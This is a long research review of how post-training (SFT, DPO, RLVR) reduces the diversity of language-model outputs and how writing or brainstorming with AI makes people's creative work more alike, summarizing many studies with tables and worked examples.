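When correct answers become less varied, users also gain less from asking repeatedly. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single attempt raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 93%, because that model had few errors left to correct and its attempts were too similar to provide independent checks.

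None of this applies directly to stories or contested questions, where no program can identify the correct answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 mini, the final Think and Instruct models' stories beat the base model's about 97% of the time, although their semantic diversity had fallen by 63%.

### Larger models and repeated stories

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger models kept less variety after post-training than smaller ones, even though larger models can represent more kinds of story. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then gave each story one-word labels for eight features, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers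 calculated the entropy of the labels.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between base and tuned models grew with size. NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, first reported this pattern for single requests. Springer and colleagues found that it also held when the model brainstormed ideas before writing. When they asked for several different stories in one conversation, the tuned models' variety increased but stayed below the base models'. With this method, variety still fell with size for Qwen but stayed roughly constant for Llama.

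These comparisons used the developers' own tuned versions, and a developer may post-train its small and large models differently. But the researchers also fine-tuned models themselves, and found that the more closely a model fitted the SFT data, the less varied its stories were. Adding more SFT examples reduced variety further. They attribute this to the narrow range of stories in the examples, which a larger model learns to imitate more exactly. The paper proposes annotation-anchored training as a remedy.

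This helps explain why adding data can either increase or reduce variety. Two million examples from new sources restored variety to Olmo 3, whereas more examples from the same narrow source would probably reduce it. However, this evidence covers only two model families, both of which predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### The effect of chat formatting

Chatbot software wraps each message in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template is a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that such templates reduce the diversity of a model's output.

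Two other observations suggest the same thing. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python program that prints a random number, the model chose numbers much more evenly. Placing the same code inside a chat undid much of the improvement. Fortier and colleagues found that the base models they tested repeated certain metaphors after an assistant-like opening.

A model may therefore give a narrow range of responses as an assistant and a wider range in other contexts. This is compatible with the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that the narrowing lies in the weights, because training could teach the model to respond narrowly whenever the chat markers are present. Their test removed the written reasoning but did not test the effect of the markers.

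### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This is only limited evidence against theories that the reward objective causes mode collapse, because in most areas the training changed the models very little. On GSM8K, they answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. GPT-4.1 mini chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Most of these models were rewarded for other tasks, so their training did not encourage them to write stories differently.

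When reinforcement learning changed the responses, variety sometimes fell sharply. The version trained on general rewards answered everyday instructions better than the base model in 77% of comparisons, but its semantic diversity on them fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. A code version trained for longer raised the success rate on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its overall diversity was slightly higher than the base model's, but diversity among its correct answers was lower, at 0.071 compared with 0.123.

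Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. The version trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity across all tasks, while the version trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test of a program allows less variety in solutions.

These experiments also differ from RLHF in giving every correct answer the same score and using no KL penalty. Their results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning inevitably causes mode collapse. In the Think line, reinforcement learning applied after SFT and DPO even increased diversity slightly. But the experiments do not test the theory that small differences in human preference become large differences in probability. Testing it would require applying preference tuning directly to a base model.

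### Why studies blame different stages

Karouzos and colleagues list earlier studies that attribute repetition to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. In the reasoning study, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that as SFT made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, the model became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline.

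The training stages that reduce diversity can differ by task, even within one model. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage of the Olmo 3 Instruct line on four tasks, again as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Task | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests from real users (WildBench) | −61% | −2% | −1% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −37% | −44% | 0% |
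| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7% | −48% | −12% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39% | +21% | −37% |

The training stage that appears responsible for the loss of diversity depends on the benchmark. It is SFT on WildBench and DPO on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, DPO increased diversity, but reinforcement learning then reduced it to below its level before DPO.

The order of the stages matters too, because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier ones have left. If SFT has already made the responses nearly identical, DPO will appear to reduce diversity very little. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF caused a large loss of diversity relative to the SFT model, which is compatible with SFT causing an even larger loss in another model. Jang and colleagues measured random choices in Olmo 2 and found that every stage moved the model further from the target.

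Whether a training stage appears to reduce diversity can also depend on the measure. The final round of reinforcement learning in the Think line slightly increased diversity of meaning but reduced diversity of wording on nearly all tasks.

Researchers can make these comparisons only when a developer publishes a model's intermediate versions and describes its training data. Outsiders can usually access only the finished versions of the main commercial models, so they can measure how repetitive those models are but cannot trace the repetition to a training stage. The strongest evidence about stages comes from a model with only 7 billion parameters.

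## When fewer answers means better answers

Some of the variety that post-training removes is mistakes and irrelevant answers, and losing these does no harm. The harmless share of the loss varies a lot between tasks. In Olmo 3, the removal of errors explained most of the fall in variety on one programming benchmark, but little of the fall on instructions with checkable rules.

### Several views in one answer

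In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that tuned models lose little useful information. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, drawing five responses to each. On the contested questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two responses (where 1 means the same set of words) rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat version. But responses also became about eleven times longer, and GPT-4's average rating of their helpfulness rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

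The researchers then had GPT-4 judge how much of each base response the chat model's answer covered. When a base response contained something the chat model's answer lacked, the extra material was usually unhelpful. On the contested questions, most base responses took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different responses, to Overton pluralism, where one response contains several views.

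For someone who wants an overview, the longer answer is clearly better. It can still make people more alike, because everyone who asks gets the same overview. The argument also does not extend to stories or jokes, since a model cannot merge five stories into one and keep them all. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so it may rate a response as unhelpful partly because the response differs from what a tuned model would write.

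### Diversity among usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only usable variety. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified little more than the input format, and sampled 32 programs for each from versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the tests. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number generated.

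Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first produces 10 valid programs, all different, and the second produces 28, of which only 14 are different. The second model repeats itself more, but it has higher effective diversity, because 44% of its 32 programs are both valid and distinct, compared with 31% for the first. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT or base models, although their valid programs included more duplicates than those of SFT models.

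A developer who wants many working programs should therefore use the preference-tuned model. But if two users each ask for one program and both get a valid one, they are more likely to get the same one from that model. The standard for validity is also low, since a program that returns its input would pass.

Preference-tuned models also scored higher on 100 story prompts, but the result depends heavily on the scoring formula. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and the researchers multiplied each pair's two quality ratings by its dissimilarity. Halving the quality of every story would therefore cut the score by three-quarters, while halving the dissimilarity would cut it by half. The tuned models' stories were less varied than the base models' when measured by dissimilarity alone.

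### Tasks that reward unpredictability

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested tasks where predictability is a handicap. They had Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter models. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of hide-and-seek rounds.

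| Version | Hide-and-seek, won | Rock-paper-scissors, won | Rock-paper-scissors, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76% | 34% | 49% |
| Tulu 3, SFT only | 53% | 26% | 48% |
| Tulu 3, SFT and DPO | 35% | 21% | 55% |
| Tulu 3, all stages | 33% | 22% | 56% |
| Llama Instruct | 31% | 17% | 67% |

The base model did best in both games, though it was still some way from random play. The practical loss is probably small, because few opponents can see a model's probabilities, and an assistant with software tools can call a random-number generator.

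West and Potts had paid raters compare four-line poems by a 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions of it, with five poems from each model on each of four topics. The raters judged a base-model poem the most original on every topic, but they found the tuned models' poems the most pleasant. In one comparison, the base model's poem described coffee acting on the brain's receptors, while the tuned models' poems praised its aroma.

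The raters did not usually prefer the original poems. A base model wrote the overall favourite on one topic, but its poems had the lowest median preference rank. Across all the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such ratings would favour pleasant poems. The evidence covers only four topics, and picking the best of five poems favours a model whose quality varies.

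### Which differences matter for which task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that whether people want variety, and what kind, depends on the task. They distinguish eight types of task.

| Task type | Example | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
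| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | Different methods, same answer |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different plot, tone, genre or other creative elements |
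| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

To test these definitions, 22 people judged whether the responses in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half saw the definition for the task type and half saw only a general one, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models given the task-specific definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the verdicts of the group that saw only the general definition, compared with 0.78 for measures based on embeddings and 0.63 for those based on vocabulary. On questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embeddings was only 0.43, presumably because rewording an answer changes its embedding but not its content.

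The study had only 15 pairs for each type and left out mathematics. The types also specify which differences matter but not how many different answers are enough. The right number is hardest to settle for writing and advice, where Jiang and colleagues found that people often disagree about which response is better.

### Repeated attempts

Even when a problem has only one correct answer, variety can help a model find it. Some software generates several programs and keeps one that passes the tests, so only one has to pass. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers average this over all the problems in a benchmark.

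Suppose model A can solve 80% of problems, each with probability 0.9, and never solves the rest. Model B can solve 95%, each with probability 0.3.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 94.7% |

Model A is much better for someone who asks once, but model B is better from the sixth attempt on if there is a way to identify the correct answer. On a problem model B can solve, about 5 of its 16 attempts are correct, so a user who can't check them may be worse off than with model A.

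Pass@k does not measure how varied the correct answers are. A model that uses one method to solve a problem has the same pass@k as a model that uses ten, if their success rates are equal. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by having it imitate its own shortest correct solutions. The wording of correct solutions was about 15% less varied after GRPO, yet both versions solved about 97% of problems within 32 attempts.

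### Whether RLVR narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found real models that behave like A and B. Models trained with RLVR did better when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but often reduces the number they can solve at all.

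Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains why pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% on one attempt, but 94% on four. In the paper's experiments, SFT made success on each problem more all-or-nothing.

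*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the finding for models trained with reinforcement learning. Models that improved when given one attempt generally also improved when given 5 or 10. But 10 attempts are too few to rule out the reversals that Yue and colleagues found when models were given more.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026) posed a stronger challenge. It tested nine public RLVR models, including four that earlier work had used as evidence of narrowing. Only one reversal passed a statistical test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on response length cut off base models' long answers more often, which could hide a reversal or create one. Some losses were statistically supported when the limit was 32,000 tokens, so the failed tests at shorter limits are weak evidence that nothing was lost.

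Training for too long may cause much of the narrowing. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and averaged its results on two difficult benchmarks.

| Passes through the training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
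| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

About half of the fall in pass@256 came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The base model might have solved some of the newly solved problems with more attempts, since a problem that it solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

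*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why rare solutions are vulnerable. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and training draws attempts in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups contain no correct answer. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward within a group, so those groups provide no training signal for the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution rarer.

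*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, once strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem. A model that can match its strategy to the problem can improve on one kind of problem without getting worse at another.

Reinforcement learning can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing its steps. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of 50 steps succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts, so it can now find a solution that was practically out of reach, even though no single step is new.

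*AuXSpec* (November 2026) provides the clearest example of such a gain. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. The version trained with reinforcement learning beat its SFT starting point at every number of attempts, scoring 96.3% against 85.7% at 256 attempts. It solved 33 problems that the SFT version did not, and missed only one that the SFT version solved. The comparison does not include the original base model, which might have solved some of the 33.

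Training on a teacher's solutions can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. When each round of training also included a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add abilities where RLVR alone did not.

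Narrowing is therefore a common risk of RLVR, but it is not inevitable. It seems most likely when training continues on problems the model already solves and rarely samples solutions to the harder ones.

### How to judge a reported loss

A reported loss of variety matters if the missing answers were acceptable and someone would have used them. To check whether they were acceptable, researchers can sample the base and tuned models on the same requests and pick out the kinds of answer that only the base model gives. A program can then test those answers, or people can rate them without knowing which model wrote them.

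Whether the second condition holds depends on the use. A mathematics solution that the model rarely produces is useful to someone who can run and check 256 attempts, but not to a pupil who asks once. Most raters would not have chosen the base model's poems, but an editor looking for something unusual might have.

Asking users whether they are satisfied is not enough to show that fewer answers are better, because the people who would have benefited from more variety may not be the users. A novelist may be happy with a heroine called Elena Vasquez, while readers who keep seeing that name in different books would have preferred another.

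## Experiments with people who write and brainstorm with AI

People who use a repetitive model may still produce varied work, because they choose what to ask for and can edit or reject what they get. Researchers have tested this by having some people work with AI and others without it, then measuring how similar the results are within each group. Most find that AI makes people's work somewhat more alike, but how much depends on the task and on how much AI text people keep.

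### Co-writing with a base model and a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared how a base model and a tuned model affect the people using them. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base GPT-3 model, davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained model from the earlier dispute over mode collapse.

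When writers pressed a key, the model offered five possible continuations of their text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them. They used the two models about equally. With either one, they accepted a suggestion around 70% of the time, and the model supplied about a third of the finished text.

To compare content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points. They measured the similarity of the lists with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also grouped similar key points and counted the distinct ones that remained. The share in the table uses one of four similarity cut-offs, all of which gave the same ranking.

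| Measure | No AI | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than those written with the base model or alone. Essays written with the base model were not significantly more alike than those written alone. The tuned model's effect was small, raising average similarity by about 8%.

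The test for the similarity result treats each essay's score as independent, but every score depends on the other essays in the group, so the result is less certain than it looks. The fall in distinct key points is better supported because Padmakumar and He checked it with a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with what random regrouping would produce.

The writing software recorded whether the person or the model wrote each character, so the researchers could trace where the similarity came from. The key points that people wrote themselves were about equally similar whichever model they used. The key points from the tuned model were more alike than those from the base model. The tuned model's five suggestions for a single request also resembled each other more, with a similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the base model.

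Writers therefore seem to have passed on the model's lack of variety without changing how they wrote their own sentences. Other experiments, however, have found that a model set up to argue for one side can shift its users' opinions. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models date from 2020 and late 2022 respectively and may differ in other ways.

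### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave people ideas from AI but no finished text. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas or change the request. Of those offered ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

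Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. "Usefulness" covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a published book. The table shows the changes relative to stories by people who worked alone.

| Outcome | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
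| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| The same rise in similarity, as a share of the range among unaided stories | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Doshi and Hauser computed the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Scores among the unaided stories spanned only 8.10 points, and the researchers reported the increases as percentages of this range. The 10.7% increase was therefore less than one point on the full scale, and does not mean that the stories became 10.7% more similar.

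It is reasonable to compare the increase with the range, because stories on a few set topics cover only a small part of the full scale. However, the range depends on the two most extreme stories, so one unusual story could make the same increase look smaller.

The AI ideas are a likely source of the similarity. Stories by writers who could request them were about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than unaided stories were. Offering writers more ideas raised the ratings further but did not clearly restore variety, since the difference between 0.87 and 0.72 is well within the margin of error.

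The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Doshi and Hauser measured creativity beforehand with the ten-word Divergent Association Task. With up to five AI ideas available, the novelty ratings of low scorers' stories rose by 10.7% and their usefulness ratings by 11.5%. The highest scorers' stories were rated well even without AI, and access to it made little difference to those ratings.

### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

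Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, found a loss of variety across different users' ideas. Users could not have seen this in their own work, though they could have noticed themselves fixating on one kind of idea. The study analysed 1,271 ideas from 33 people. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak.

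Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, but each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people. Participants also produced more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed ones, but felt less responsible for them.

The similarity arose even though the researchers had told participants to try to think of ideas that nobody else would have. But the study had no group without a tool, so the cards may have made ideas more varied than usual. If they did, the difference overstates the effect of ChatGPT.

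Other brainstorming experiments also found less variety among ideas produced with AI. According to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Meincke and colleagues found that 94% of toy designs produced with AI overlapped with others in concept, compared with none of those produced without it. This figure is not comparable with a small rise in average similarity, because one close match is enough to make a design count as overlapping, even if it differs from all the others. The same review describes an experiment in which people who used an image generator while brainstorming produced fewer and less varied ideas.

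### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested whether some people's writing changes more than others' when writing becomes more alike. They gave 118 Indian and American participants writing tasks designed to bring out cultural practices and values. They compared writing done without AI to writing done with AI suggestions that appeared within the text as participants wrote.

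The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns. They also saved Americans more effort than Indians, who had to do more work to get a similar benefit. When a suggestion fits badly, the writer has to either correct it or accept something less like their own style, so the people whose writing differs most from the model's defaults have the strongest practical reason to accept its suggestions.

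Average similarity would not show who had changed, because it could rise by the same amount whether Indian and American writers moved equally far towards a shared style or only the Indian writers moved. The study supports the claim that the change was uneven, but its evidence for a general "Western" style comes only from American participants.

### How large the average effect is

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with and without AI. On average, AI made what people produced more similar. The effect was small but statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation.

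If similarity scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. A reader comparing two pieces would therefore learn very little about which writer had used AI.

Doshi and Hauser's result is similar in size. The range of about 95 scores drawn from a normal distribution is usually around five standard deviations, so the range of 8.10 points in their data suggests a standard deviation of about 1.6. The increases of 0.72 and 0.87 points would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

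A small average effect can still mean that one idea becomes very common. Suppose 1,000 people would each write a story with a different plot, but AI leads 100 of them to use the same one. Only about 1% of pairs of stories share a plot, so average similarity hardly changes. But an editor who reads all 1,000 stories will see that plot 100 times.

The size of the effect depends on the type of task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. The other three categories did not clearly differ from each other.

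One possible reason is that people rely more on AI suggestions when a problem needs a workable solution. A defined problem also has fewer sensible solutions, so two people who follow the model's advice are more likely to reach the same one.

Besides laboratory experiments, the meta-analysis includes a few comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons also showed a small loss of variety, but people were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over time could have contributed.

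### Individual gains and collective losses

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what benefits them individually and the group ends up worse off. A writer whose stories get better ratings with AI has a reason to keep using it. If every writer does the same, stories become more alike.

Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how much they value variety. Suppose each of 100 writers can use AI to raise the value of their own story by 5 points, but doing so lowers the value of each of the other 99 stories by 0.1 points, because they seem less fresh. Every writer gains by using AI, whatever the others do, but if all of them use it, each gains 5 points and loses 9.9. If the loss to each other story were only 0.02 points, each writer would lose about 2 points and still come out ahead, so the reduced variety would not create a social dilemma.

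The experiment measured the individual gain but not the harm from lost variety. Each evaluator read only six stories, two on each topic, so they had little chance to notice plots that recurred across the collection. This helps explain why the AI-assisted stories got higher novelty ratings despite being more alike. Someone who had read a hundred stories might have given lower ratings.

The problem could partly correct itself if readers or publishers rewarded unusual work, since a distinctive story becomes more valuable when most others are alike. But writers would need to recognise when their own work was ordinary. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who used AI rated their stories as neither more nor less novel than writers who didn't. The most creative writers in that experiment requested AI ideas as often as the least creative, although the ideas barely improved the most creative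 writers' stories. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, individual participants' lists were equally varied with either tool.

### Paying people to be original

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reward for originality would restore variety. Two hundred people wrote short stories in one experiment, and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera in another. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers promised half the participants bonuses for being original compared with others, and the rest bonuses for technical quality.

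Most people with access to AI asked for at least one complete draft (91% in the story task and 83% in the pitch task). These first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes, which removed much of the similarity. On the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were.

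Even so, the final texts written with AI were significantly more alike than those written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings. These comparisons applied seven related measures to the same texts, so they are far from independent, but they show that the result does not depend on a single embedding model. In the story task, differences in wording had almost disappeared by the end, while differences in meaning and style remained. Participants planned their stories for up to five minutes before the AI became available, but this did not prevent the similarity either.

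The originality bonus made AI-assisted pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. The effects on stories were mostly in the same direction but not significant. The bonus did not bring variety up to the level of people writing alone in either task. It also slightly reduced technical quality, but among pitches with the same quality score, those by people promised the bonus were still more varied.

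People offered the originality bonus kept less AI text. In their median pitch, 67% of three-word phrases came from the AI, compared with 87% under the quality bonus. In the story task, people offered the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Their own editing seems to have mattered more than the extra time spent on prompts.

This fits Padmakumar and He's finding that the similarity came from text the model supplied. It also fits a field experiment with 758 management consultants, described in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, in which those who delegated more and edited less got more generic results. But the researchers did not assign people to edit more or less. People with unusual ideas may be more likely to reject AI text, and their work would then be more varied both because of their ideas and because they used less of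 the AI's text.

### Whether practised users avoid the problem

People with more experience of writing with AI do not seem to be better at getting something distinctive from it. In Jo and Raghavan's study, people who kept a lot of AI text in their stories reported more such experience than those who kept little, averaging 1.84 compared with 1.26 on a five-point scale. The experienced users' prompts were not noticeably more sophisticated.

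This is a correlation from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and experience is not the same as skill. But most of Anderson and colleagues' participants were also regular users (24 of 33 used text-based AI at least weekly), and ChatGPT still made their ideas more alike.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that AI improved student essays and made their structure more alike, but that a different prompt could make the same model increase variety. A practised user could therefore avoid the effect in principle, but ordinary users' reports of their experience are a poor guide to whether they avoid it.

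### Short tasks and shared prompts

Most of these experiments gave people a single short session and a task they had not chosen. Shared topics make everyone's work more alike, but they do not explain the difference between the groups, because people working without AI had the same topics. Shared topics could still exaggerate the effect of AI, because the answers a model gives most often depend on the request, and people who chose their own topics would make more varied requests.

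Doshi and Hauser's design was especially likely to produce similarity, because every writer on a topic sent GPT-4 the same request. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, each request included whatever the writer had written so far, and the tuned model still made essays more alike. Jo and Raghavan's participants wrote their own prompts and could revise the results. The effect therefore does not require identical requests, but none of these experiments measured how much it would shrink if people also chose their own subjects.

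The effect can also depend on the AI's role. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and Gemini 2.5 agents played in groups that tried to find a hidden word. People made significantly more unique guesses when their group included AI agents. These agents contributed their own guesses to the group's search, whereas a writing assistant advises separate users, who may each adopt its advice. The game also had a correct answer, so the result may not apply to stories.

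The experiments on writing assistants do not cover handing whole tasks to AI, which people increasingly do. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research, the human stays in charge and the AI makes suggestions. When AI carries out most of the steps, the person may have fewer chances to make the result their own, and later AI edits could remove what they added.

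### Newer models

The best-known experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that more capable models could write responses better suited to each person's context and style, which would reduce similarity. Jo and Raghavan still found the effect with GPT-5 mini, though that is a small model.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested the larger GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with essay topics from the same *New York Times* series that Padmakumar and He used. They analysed essays by 247 people, who wrote alone, with one of the two assistants, or with both in different roles. The assistants gave brief feedback, and people could ask them questions.

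| Group | Average similarity between key points | Gain in essay quality over writing alone, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Using one AI assistant made people's ideas slightly but significantly more alike than working without AI (*p* = 0.033). This is weak evidence, because the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three groups. With two assistants, people's ideas were almost exactly as similar as without AI. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more variety than one, but the difference between those two groups was not significant (*p* = 0.065).

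The quality scores came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants and may have given higher scores to essays that followed its own advice. Human ratings of 83 essays agreed fairly well with its scores, which makes a large bias less likely. The rise in similarity may have been small partly because people had only five minutes per essay and the assistants were told to offer suggestions instead of solutions. An assistant that drafts the whole essay could have a larger effect.

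### After people stop using AI

In the experiment reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. During the five days of use, ChatGPT improved its users' performance, and their work became increasingly alike. When they worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30, their performance had returned to its original level, but the similarity remained. If they had merely been copying ChatGPT's suggestions, their work should have become varied again once they stopped using it.

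This seems to conflict with Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own sentences were unaffected. But their writers used each model for one essay at a time, whereas the students used ChatGPT repeatedly. Padmakumar and He warn that repeated use could have different effects.

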